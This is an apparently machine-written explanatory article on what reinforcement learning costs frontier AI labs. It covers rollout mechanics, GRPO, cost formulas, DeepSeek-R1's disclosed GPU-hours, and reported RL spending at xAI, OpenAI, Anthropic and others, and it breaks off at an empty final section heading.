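# The rising cost of reinforcement learning at frontier AI labs, and whether being able to run it anywhere helps those who cannot pay for it

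## What a reinforcement-learning run does and how its cost is worked out

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that takes in text and writes more one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the first stage and for years by far the most expensive, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text, typically trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage, the developer gives the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL produced the "reasoning models", which write out long chains of working before they answer. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first widely known one. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was the first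 strong one whose developer described the method in detail.

RL uses computers differently from pretraining because the model has to write its own training data by attempting tasks, rather than learning from text that already exists. Every adjustment changes how the model behaves, so old attempts become outdated and it has to write new ones. RL also works best where a computer can check the result quickly. The research group Epoch AI points out in a primer on reasoning models that a proof assistant can verify a mathematical proof in moments, whereas a robot arm may need several minutes for one try at loading a dishwasher.

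Many separate machines can write out attempts with little contact between them, so it looks as if a developer without a giant data centre could run RL on scattered, rented hardware. Whether that helps a developer with little money depends on the total cost of the attempts.

### One step of the loop

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the settings of the run that produced R1-Zero, so a step of that run can serve as the example. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a first version of R1, by RL alone, starting from its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3.

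Each training step uses 32 questions. The model writes 16 rollouts for each question, making 512 per step. A rollout is one complete attempt, including all the reasoning. In practice, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and then took 16 training steps on them. A checker scores every rollout. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one; for code, it compiles the program and runs tests. Where no such check exists, as in open-ended chat, developers use another model as the judge.

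The scores become a training signal through comparison within each group of 16. If r is a rollout's score, its "advantage" is

```
advantage = (r − mean score of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)
```

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The trainer is the set of machines that turns scored rollouts into an update of the weights. It makes the tokens of the right attempts slightly more likely and those of the wrong attempts slightly less likely, with limits on how far one update can move the model. DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

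If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from rollouts the developer has already paid for. The team behind Olmo 3, a fully open model, discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Before the run for its smaller model, the team also generated eight rollouts per question to weed out questions the model already got right more than 62.5% of the time.

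The step ends when the new weights go back to the generating machines. In the simplest design the stages wait for each other, but many recent systems overlap them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a set-up in which a larger group of inference machines streams finished rollouts into a buffer, a small group of training machines draws batches from it and pushes new weights back, and separate services do the scoring. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the start-up Reflection AI kept 110,000 rollouts going at once while training its open-weight model Beam (one whose weights anyone can download), and sent out new weights in 12 seconds. The training tokens came, on average, from a version of the model five updates old.

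In *Seer*, a paper from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, Qin, He and colleagues (2025) argue that training on old rollouts makes faults harder to trace and can lower the model's final quality. They write that many practitioners still prefer to wait for new ones.

### Why most of the work is inference

Most of the machine time in an RL run goes to inference, which means running the model to produce text rather than changing its weights. Qin and colleagues timed three production workloads and found that rollouts, the inference stage, took 63% to 87% of each iteration. For Kimi K2, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, rollouts took 87% of the time, training took 10%, and moving the new weights took 3%.

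Generation's share of a run depends on how long the attempts are. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) includes measurements of 49% on an ordinary workload and 58% on a variant with longer reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% where attempts can run to 16,000 tokens. The Olmo 3 team, whose attempts averaged 14,628 tokens, used 20 machines for generation and 8 for training on its 32-billion-parameter model. The 8 training machines were still idle three quarters of the time. The team estimates that inference used about 5 times as much compute as training for that model and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter one.

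The cause is memory. A model writes one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chip must fetch the weights from memory, along with a cache of intermediate results for all the text so far. It performs only a couple of operations with each weight it fetches, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Fetching the weights once and using them for many rollouts in parallel helps a good deal, but each rollout's cache takes up memory, which limits how many can run at once. Qin and colleagues describe the cache of a single long attempt growing from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes. The trainer uses its chips much more efficiently because it receives finished text and can process all the tokens of a rollout together.

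Uneven lengths make this worse, because a few very long rollouts can hold up a whole batch while most chips sit idle. In one of Moonshot's workloads, waiting for these long rollouts took up nearly half the rollout time. The Olmo 3 team calculated that it would have wasted up to 54% of its generating compute if each machine had waited for the longest rollout in its batch. It avoided this by starting a new rollout whenever an old one finished. Better software of this kind can greatly reduce the cost of a run. The team first trained its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in about 15 days, and later repeated the run in 6 days with similar results.

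### Two separate barriers

Someone who wants to train a frontier model needs many chips with very fast links at a single site, and enough money to cover the total cost. These two obstacles are easy to confuse.

Pretraining needs fast links because thousands of chips share one calculation and exchange intermediate results throughout. In Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Ege Erdil estimates this traffic for DeepSeek-V3, a "mixture-of-experts" model that sends each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks. Sending the tokens one way to those sub-networks meant moving about 100 billion gigabytes over the run. With 2,048 chips at 50 gigabytes per second each, that alone would have taken more than 11 days of a 55-day run, and the full traffic was several times larger. DeepSeek coped by sending data while the chips were computing and by keeping most of the traffic on the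 fastest short-range links. Such techniques would not make the same design workable over ordinary connections between cities.

The machines that generate text in RL do not exchange comparable amounts of data with one another. Each needs enough linked chips to hold a copy of the model, a supply of tasks, updated weights from time to time, and a way to send text back. Rollouts can therefore run at separate sites joined by ordinary network links, and several groups have built systems that do this. The trainer still needs fast links, but it can be a much smaller cluster.

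None of this changes the number of GPU-hours (one AI chip for one hour, the usual unit for renting compute). Reflection AI's main RL run for Beam used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks. That is about 7 million GPU-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek assumed that price for a much older chip, and it is probably too low for the GB300. A university group that could rent chips in twenty cities would not need a single large site, but it would still have to pay the $14 million.

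### From tasks to dollars

The bill follows from four multiplications and divisions:

```
tokens     =  tasks × rollouts per task × tokens per rollout
FLOP       =  tokens × active parameters × (about 2 to generate + about 6 to train)
GPU-hours  =  FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)
dollars    =  GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour
```

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. "Active" parameters are those that the model uses for a given token. An ordinary model uses all of its parameters for every token, but DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6, made up of about 2 for a forward pass over the finished text and about 4 for the backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight. Utilisation is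 the fraction of the chip's advertised top speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI converts published FLOP figures into dollars using the last two lines, with utilisation and a rental price as inputs.

The 2 and the 6 are approximations. DeepSeek's loop includes another forward pass through a frozen reference copy of the model, which adds about 2 more. Attention, the mechanism by which the model uses earlier text, requires more computation as the text gets longer.

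To take a small example, Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, for only 90 RL steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, or about 46,000 rollouts in total. Epoch AI estimated from a graph that the rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, but was unsure of the figure. If it is right, the run produced about 460 million tokens and needed about 5e19 FLOP. On an Nvidia H100, which peaks at about 1e15 FLOP per second, that takes 48 GPU-hours at 30% utilisation, or about $100 at $2 an hour. At 3% utilisation, it takes about 480 GPU-hours and costs nearly $1,000. Developers seldom publish the utilisation of their RL runs.

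### DeepSeek-R1's bill

R1 is the best-documented strong reasoning model, partly because outsiders estimated its cost before DeepSeek disclosed it. By early 2025, DeepSeek had published the number of training steps and a graph of response lengths, but not the number of questions and rollouts per step. Erdil assumed 1,024 questions per step and 64 rollouts per question, based on DeepSeek's earlier work. Over 8,000 steps, with an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout, this gave about 2 trillion tokens.

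Erdil counted 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, though he derived that figure differently from the calculation above. DeepSeek-V3's attention requires an unusual amount of arithmetic, so he counted 4 for generation and 4 for the backward pass, with no second forward pass. The total was 6.1e23 FLOP, or about 20% of the 3e24 used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining had taken 2.66 million GPU-hours on H800 chips at about 23% utilisation, worth $5.3 million at $2 an hour. If RL ran at similar utilisation, it would have cost about $1 million. As a check, Erdil priced the 2 trillion tokens at what DeepSeek charged its own customers and got between $600,000 and $2.2 million.

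DeepSeek gave its own figure in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the paper. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) lists 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for the final R1. The total is 147,000 hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. This excludes the roughly $6 million that the base model cost, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

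A threefold miss looks respectable for an estimate made from outside. The parts of it were much further off, and they happened to cancel. For R1-Zero, the stage that Erdil modelled in detail:

| | Epoch AI's estimate | From the settings in *DeepSeek-R1* |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Rollouts per step | 65,536 (1,024 × 64) | 512 (32 × 16) |
| Rollouts in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
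| Average tokens per rollout | 4,000 | 4,000 to 10,000 (assumed) |
| Tokens | 2.1 trillion | 21 to 53 billion |
| FLOP | 6e23 | 0.6e22 to 1.6e22 |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | about $1 million | $202,000 |

The average response length in the right-hand column is a guess. Responses lengthened sharply after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the cap to 65,536 tokens, so the true average was probably above 4,000 tokens. The 10,000 figure is a generous upper estimate.

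DeepSeek thus generated about a hundredth as many rollouts as Erdil assumed. He had flagged these settings as the largest uncertainty in his calculation. But the cost was only five times lower, because the chips did far less arithmetic per GPU-hour than he expected. Dividing FLOP by GPU-hours gives between 0.6e17 and 1.6e17 FLOP per GPU-hour for R1-Zero, which is between an eighteenth and a seventh of the roughly 1.1e18 for pretraining on the same type of chip. This corresponds to a utilisation of roughly 1% to 3%. Erdil had considered an RL utilisation as low as 5% and judged it unrealistic.

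R1-Zero took about 4% of the GPU time of pretraining and between 0.2% and 0.5% of the FLOP. These figures should replace the 20% figure, which Epoch AI later used as a starting point for guessing o1's compute.

### Equal GPU time is not equal FLOP

The gap between those percentages also appears outside DeepSeek. By the formula, training does three times as much arithmetic per token as generation (6 against 2), yet generation takes most of the time. For Kimi K2, generation took 87% of the time and training took 10%. If the same chips do both jobs, as in Moonshot's system, they did arithmetic about 26 times faster when training than when generating. This estimate ignores attention and idle time at the end of a batch, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the chips almost certainly worked faster when training.

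Commercial prices show the same pattern. Providers often charge about five times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads. When the model reads a prompt, the chip can process the tokens together, as in pretraining.

Converting between GPU-hours and FLOP requires assuming a utilisation, and that assumption can affect the result more than anything else. Nvidia disclosed that the RL stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours, close to R1's total. Epoch AI estimated this at about 1.5e23 FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation, but warned that utilisation might differ for RL. At R1-Zero's utilisation, the same hours would yield roughly a tenth of that.

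Beam, a newer and much larger case, used 6,144 GB300 chips for just under four weeks of pretraining, or at most 4.1 million GPU-hours. Its RL took 7 million GPU-hours, at least 1.7 times as many. If RL was as inefficient relative to pretraining as it was for R1-Zero, it involved only a tenth to a quarter as much arithmetic as pretraining. The true fraction is probably higher, because newer systems link more memory together and the software has improved. A claim that a lab spent as much compute on RL as on pretraining, as people have said of xAI's Grok 4, can therefore describe quite different amounts of training depending on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. For a developer who rents GPUs, the cost depends on GPU-hours.

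### What the formula leaves out

The four lines cover the chips that generate and train in one successful run. Several other costs sit outside them.

Tasks that involve tools need an environment to run in. To train a model to operate a desktop computer, for example, the developer must run large numbers of virtual desktops, which need ordinary processors and memory more than AI chips. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes a system that runs the desktops on separate machines from the model, and where a single attempt can take more than 40 minutes. Checking the model's work also costs money. DeepSeek's rule-based checkers need no AI chips, but they are slow, so the company runs them alongside other work to hide the delay. The Olmo 3 team sent its code tests to a commercial cloud service because some tests used more memory than its own machines could spare.

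The tasks add to the cost too. Reflection AI gathered several million from open repositories, vendors and its own automated pipelines, and kept nearly one million. The company calls the vendors' tasks good but expensive. Agents built a working software environment for each task that came from a real repository. Filtering the tasks also took substantial compute. For software tasks, several model judges examined each problem statement and its tests, with three independent calls on each criterion in one round. Other agents then tried to write wrong solutions that would pass the tests.

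Failed runs can add a large fraction to the total cost. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a small project that adapted existing models to Cantonese, used 1,697 GPU-hours for its main RL stage. Failed attempts raised the RL total by 46%, to 2,472 GPU-hours, while all its other training took 327. DeepSeek's $294,000 figure omits the experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model that gave the company the confidence to try the full-sized one. The Olmo 3 team found RL experiments so slow and expensive that it gave up on testing its choices systematically, and it reused the small model's mixture of tasks for the large model. Epoch AI found no figures for research costs of this kind, even from relatively open developers.

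### What longer tasks do to the bill

Tokens per rollout is the term in the formula with the most room to grow. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, collected what is known about it in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a problem from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord takes 10,000 tokens or more as typical for models of o1's generation. For longer tasks he uses figures from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about 1 million of those tokens were output. Models newer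 than o3, which dates from 2025, may well need fewer tokens for the same task, but developers have also moved on to longer tasks.

Ord emphasizes how little a model can learn from such an attempt. If the outcome is only pass or fail, a rollout yields at most one bit of information, and only when success and failure are equally likely. At a 10% success rate the figure is about 0.47 bits, and at 99% about 0.08. In pretraining, by contrast, each token provides around 3 bits for most of the run, by Ord's estimate. RL on million-token tasks therefore supplies on the order of a millionth as much information per token.

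Ord notes that these numbers are upper limits, that partial credit could raise them, and that one bit about whether a solution works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a web comment. R1-Zero is good evidence for the last point, since its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in a run that cost $202,000. The ratio of a millionth is a poor guide to how useful RL is, but the token counts behind it directly affect the cost of a run.

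If DeepSeek had repeated the R1-Zero run with the same 5.3 million rollouts, but on tasks that needed a million tokens per rollout, it would have used 100 to 250 times as many tokens. At the same cost per token, the run would have cost between $20 million and $50 million instead of $202,000. That is roughly four to ten times the cost of pretraining the base model, even though the run would have needed only about half as many arithmetic operations as pretraining.

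Even this figure is too low if the model attends to the whole attempt. Erdil estimates that attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights once the model attends to about 5,000 earlier tokens in DeepSeek-V3, or about 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 70B. In an unbroken million-token rollout, the model attends to an average of 500,000 earlier tokens, so attention in DeepSeek-V3 would take a hundred times as much arithmetic as the weights. Developers design their systems to avoid this. In Beam, five of every six attention layers cover only the previous 512 tokens, and an agent can also work from summaries of its earlier steps.

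Long rollouts also take a long time to finish. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, generating a million tokens takes about five and a half hours, not counting waits for tools or tests. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps needed 650 rounds of generation. If each round took that long, running them one after another would take about 150 days. Overlapping generation with training, as Reflection AI did, shortens the run considerably, but the developer still pays for the same number of tokens.

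## What leading labs are reported to spend on reinforcement learning

The leading American labs have disclosed much less about their RL spending than DeepSeek, which published enough for outsiders to work out what R1 cost. The public evidence comes from an essay by a chief executive, charts shown at product launches, a few sentences in announcements, and analysts' estimates based on these. Most of it consists of ratios, such as "ten times the last model" or "as much as pretraining", without dollar amounts. Converting a ratio into dollars requires assumptions, and different assumptions can change the result several-fold.

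### Early 2025: a small stage growing fast

According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. That left at most 10% for all later training, including RL.

In a January 2025 essay, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players", and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough to get huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

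Epoch AI points out that Amodei's two figures may describe particular models or be hypothetical, and that he could only guess at what other companies spent, so his remark is not a report that RL cost $1 million. Still, he knew Anthropic's numbers, and he clearly thought that no company's RL stage cost anywhere near hundreds of millions of dollars. DeepSeek later disclosed a total of $294,000 for R1, which fits his remark well because it falls between his two figures.

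When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, four months after o1, presenters on the livestream showed a chart of both models' scores on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute. On the chart, the final version of o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. The presenters did not explain what kind of compute the axis measured.

Epoch AI used the low end of the curve to infer that the axis almost certainly showed RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute, yet scored around 25%. If the axis showed total compute, that version would have had almost no pretraining and could not have solved competition problems. The argument is good, but it establishes only the ratio between o1's and o3's RL compute. OpenAI did not give an amount for o1, so the amount for o3, ten times as much, is also unknown. "Tenfold in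 four months" is also only a rough growth rate, because the gap between the two release dates may differ from the gap between the training runs.

Two other models from the period had far smaller RL stages. By Epoch AI's conversion, Nvidia's RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% of the 4e25 FLOP that Meta had used to pretrain the underlying Llama model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the figure was below 0.01%. Both models did well on benchmarks, and Nvidia's was comparable to R1 and o1. But before RL began, Nvidia had trained its model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft had used reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek and OpenAI had in effect already done part of the RL, so these cases are weak evidence about a lab that has no stronger model to copy from.

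### A forecast that the growth would slow

In May 2025 Epoch AI used this evidence to forecast how RL compute would grow. If it kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training compute "perhaps within a year". After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year at the time of the forecast.

Suppose a lab spends 100 units on pretraining and 1 on RL. Raising RL tenfold lifts the total from 101 to 110, an increase it can easily cover. The next tenfold increase takes the total to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. By then the lab needs several times as many chips, and RL can't grow faster than the supply of chips and money.

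The date when RL compute would catch up with total training compute depended on how far behind it started. Epoch AI assumed that the leading RL runs used about as much compute as R1's, estimated at 6e23 FLOP, while the largest training runs used more than 1e26 FLOP. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold a year. Total training compute grows fourfold a year, so the ratio between them shrinks by a factor of 250 a year, and RL would close a gap of about 170-fold in 11 months.

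The settings in *DeepSeek-R1* show that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning actually took around 1e22 FLOP. A pretraining run of 1e26 FLOP is about ten thousand times larger, and at the same growth rates RL would take 20 months to catch up, which is autumn 2026 counting from R1's release. The gap was smaller in GPU-hours. The pretraining run would take about 94 million H100-hours at 30% utilisation, roughly 640 times the 147,000 hours that DeepSeek used for R1, and RL would close that gap in about 14 months. OpenAI may also have been well ahead of DeepSeek, in which case the date would be earlier still.

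Epoch AI gave several reasons the growth might stall earlier. Labs could run short of hard problems with checkable answers. Skills learned on mathematics and code might not carry over to less tidy work. The experiments needed to find out which problems and scoring methods work might cost far more than the final run itself.

### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and said that it had used ten times as much compute on RL as for Grok 3. The Information called this the most striking statistic of the launch. In its launch presentation, xAI also showed the two models with equal pretraining compute, and people took the presentation to mean that Grok 4's RL stage had used as much compute as its pretraining. These figures are xAI's own claims about its product, and it gave no units for them.

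Epoch AI has estimated that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running continuously would need a little over 100 days to supply that many hours. Epoch AI based the estimate on what was known about Grok 3's training and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost in two ways. The first multiplied the hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. The second added the cost of electricity to the share of the chips' purchase price that the run used up. Both gave $490 million. Electricity is a small part of this, since Epoch AI put consumption at 310 gigawatt-hours, which costs between $25 million and $62 million at the prices it assumed. The agreement supports the price per hour but not the number of hours, because both methods start from the same 246 million hours. Epoch AI warns that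 xAI's public statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is large.

The estimate does not divide the total between pretraining and RL. That split has to come from the claim of parity, which could refer to GPU-hours or FLOP. On a competing reading of xAI's statements, Grok 4 used about 3e26 FLOP for pretraining and only about 6e25 for RL, a ratio of five to one. The table applies each reading to Epoch AI's total.

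| Reading of xAI's claim | RL's share of GPU-hours | Cost of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Equal GPU-hours | 50% | $245 million |
| Equal FLOP, with chips one fifth as productive in RL | 83% | $408 million |
| 3e26 and 6e25 FLOP, with chips equally productive | 17% | $82 million |
| 3e26 and 6e25 FLOP, with chips one fifth as productive in RL | 50% | $245 million |

The lowest figure is the least believable, because DeepSeek's chips were 7 to 18 times less productive in R1-Zero's RL than in pretraining. One fifth of pretraining productivity is, if anything, too high. At one fifth, the rival reading and equal GPU-hours for RL and pretraining describe the same run, which seems the most natural way to interpret the claims.

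The rival figures fit within Epoch AI's total only if xAI pretrained with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. At 35% utilisation, 3e26 FLOP of pretraining takes about 240 million H100-hours in 16-bit precision, which leaves almost nothing for RL. In 8-bit precision it takes about 120 million, which leaves about 126 million for RL, close to an even split. If xAI did not use 8-bit precision, either the 3e26 figure is too high or Epoch AI's total is too low, and in the second case Grok 4 may have cost nearly $1 billion.

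If Grok 4's RL cost $245 million and was ten times the size of Grok 3's, then Grok 3's cost about $25 million. Grok 3 came out in early 2025, within weeks of Amodei's essay, so either he underestimated what a competitor was spending or the parity claim overstates Grok 4's RL spending. The best available guess for Grok 4 is still in the low hundreds of millions, which means that within about six months at least one lab had reached the scale Amodei predicted.

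### Large RL stages on older base models

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. It attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training (all the stages after pretraining, of which RL is the largest) and apply it to a smaller model.

*RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base, so OpenAI's improvements over 18 months came from post-training and more RL compute. OpenAI's own data now supports this for o1 and o3. In November 2026 the company published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any RL. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange of such data between OpenAI and Anthropic,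 gives a loss of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3, as one would expect if OpenAI had barely changed the base model.

Anthropic seems to have done something similar. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, so their pretraining did not differ measurably, though equal losses don't prove that they shared a base model.

When a lab builds several models on one base model, RL's share of training spending depends on whether one model or all of them are counted. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on pretraining and then builds three models on the result, with RL stages costing $20 million, $50 million and $100 million. For the last model alone, RL costs as much as pretraining, but across all three the lab has spent $170 million on RL and $100 million on pretraining. The share for one model can therefore understate how far the lab's training budget has moved towards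 RL. It can also overstate how much a newcomer would save by starting from somebody else's base model, because the lab learned how to run the later RL stages from the earlier ones.

The most explicit claim that RL has overtaken pretraining comes from a smaller company. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, announced that it had scaled up RL twentyfold for its model Composer 1.5, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base model. The statement reaches this account second-hand, through Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog. (The blog dates the announcement to September 2025, which must be too early, as Cursor had not released the first Composer by then.)

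Cursor was describing its own run, so there is little reason to doubt the direction of the claim. But post-training can include more than RL, and the ratio doesn't show how much Cursor spent. DeepSeek pretrained V3 for $5.3 million. If Cursor's base model had cost about the same, Cursor could have made this claim after spending $6 million.

Reflection AI's figures for Beam are firmer, because the company published the number of chips and weeks for each stage. RL accounted for about 63% or more of the GPU-hours for the two stages together. No comparable breakdown supports the common claim that RL uses most of the compute at the largest labs. The newsletter Signal to Noise wrote in early 2026 that 80% of the compute for training frontier models now goes to post-training, but the source of that number is unclear and it deserves little weight. Better figures may be coming. Anthropic's *Measurements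 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

The most important recent evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. His article *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), on whether labs should use pretraining loss to decide when to slow down, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on social media and added that many of the models had used far less.

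What that number implies about the cost of RL depends on whether it covers all of training. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish clarified that it does include post-training and RL. Any conclusion about RL costs drawn from the number therefore relies heavily on a brief social media reply relayed by a third party.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI development because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need huge amounts of it. This seems at first to conflict with McCandlish's statement, but the two are compatible if Kaplan meant the RL that Anthropic does across all its research, with thousands of training environments, and McCandlish meant the RL stage of a single released model.

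The disclosure is credible because Kaplan and McCandlish know the real figures and Anthropic had said something similar before. Willison (2025) recorded a statement from the company that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though later models would be much bigger. Anthropic does have an interest in showing that its best-known models fall below 1e26 FLOP, because laws in California and New York use that threshold to decide which models count as frontier models, and the company has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 1e25. But this would be a strange claim to invent, since people would then ask why the models had escaped the rules.

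The bigger difficulty is knowing what Anthropic counted. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, noted in reply to backslashN that the figure does not specify the precision of the arithmetic, and an 8-bit operation costs about half as much as a 16-bit one. He also suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI keep pretraining their existing models instead of starting from scratch, and that Anthropic may have produced Claude Opus 4.8 partly by distillation (training it on the outputs of its larger model Mythos). It is unknown whether the count for such a model includes the training it inherited. The count almost certainly excludes what Anthropic spent on training Mythos.

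### What 1e26 FLOP costs

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) prices training runs by assuming 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. For RL, it gives a utilisation of 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, which reflects how uncertain the figure is. The table uses 30% utilisation for pretraining, 10% for RL and $2 an hour on an H100 at 16-bit precision.

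| How the 1e26 FLOP divides | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All pretraining | 94 million | $190 million |
| Three quarters pretraining, one quarter RL (equal GPU-hours) | 140 million | $280 million |
| Half pretraining, half RL | 187 million | $370 million |
| All RL | 281 million | $560 million |

Changing the rental price within Denain and Wu's range would lower these figures by up to a quarter or raise them by up to half. The utilisation of RL matters more. If it were 3%, the top of the range for R1-Zero, an even split of FLOP would cost about $1 billion. Anthropic can lower the cost by using newer chips that do more arithmetic per dollar than an H100, and may also use 8-bit precision for part of the work. A ceiling of $200 million to $400 million seems reasonable for most of the 2026 Claude models, with many of them well below it.

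A run at that ceiling is a small expense for Anthropic. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that covers far more than training.

### The models above the ceiling

"Most" allows for exceptions, which are probably the strongest models. Nesov thinks the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 1e26 FLOP for Mythos, for Fable (its most capable released line), and probably for Opus 5.5. He assumes 3e26 for the first Fable 5. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, quotes a guess of about 1e27 for that model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, based on Anthropic's total compute supply. The analysis adds that extrapolating the long-run trend in training compute gives roughly the same figure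 for such a model.

If used entirely for pretraining on H100s, 3e26 FLOP would cost about $560 million and 1e27 FLOP about $1.9 billion. Both figures would be higher if some of the compute went to RL. Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run to January 2027, and Nesov guesses that the run will use 1.5e27 FLOP.

None of these figures comes from Anthropic, and McCandlish complained that people usually overestimate how much compute Claude models take. Nesov had estimated 3e26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic for the Opus 4 models. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the hardware behind them.

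### Has the bill kept racing ahead?

Both parts of Epoch AI's forecast look broadly right. RL caught up with pretraining, at least in GPU-hours. According to xAI, this had happened by July 2025, much sooner than the forecast implied. By 2026, RL had overtaken pretraining at Cursor and Reflection AI. There is too little evidence here to give a date for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

The very fast growth also stopped. If RL compute had grown tenfold every four months from R1's level of about 1e22 FLOP in January 2025, it would have reached 1e26 in May 2026 and more than 5e27 by December. Most Claude models of 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP for pretraining and RL combined. It is much harder to tell whether RL compute has since settled at fourfold growth a year, as Epoch AI expected.

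The forecast was based on the assumption that total training compute would keep rising and that RL compute would rise to meet it. It did not account for labs using RL as a substitute for bigger pretraining runs. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, applying more RL to a smaller model, and used less total training compute than it had for GPT-4.5.

The cost of a final training run may not keep rising out of reach. Grok 4, released in mid-2025, probably took more compute to train than most of the Claude models released a year later. Kaplan thinks that a developer with no limit on its pace of research could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 1e26 FLOP, because better algorithms now account for most of the progress.

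The disclosure suggests that Anthropic's runs were always smaller than outsiders assumed, more than that they have stopped growing. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $30 million in early 2025, it used about 1.6e25 FLOP at the conversion above. Growth of four times a year would bring that to about 6e25 in early 2026 and 1e26 by the summer. A year in which most Claude models used less than 1e26 FLOP is therefore close to what the old trend predicts.

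So matching a typical frontier model of 2026 from scratch would take at most a few hundred million dollars of compute for the final run at these prices, and possibly much less. Matching Mythos or Fable could cost several times as much.

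## What additional reinforcement-learning compute buys

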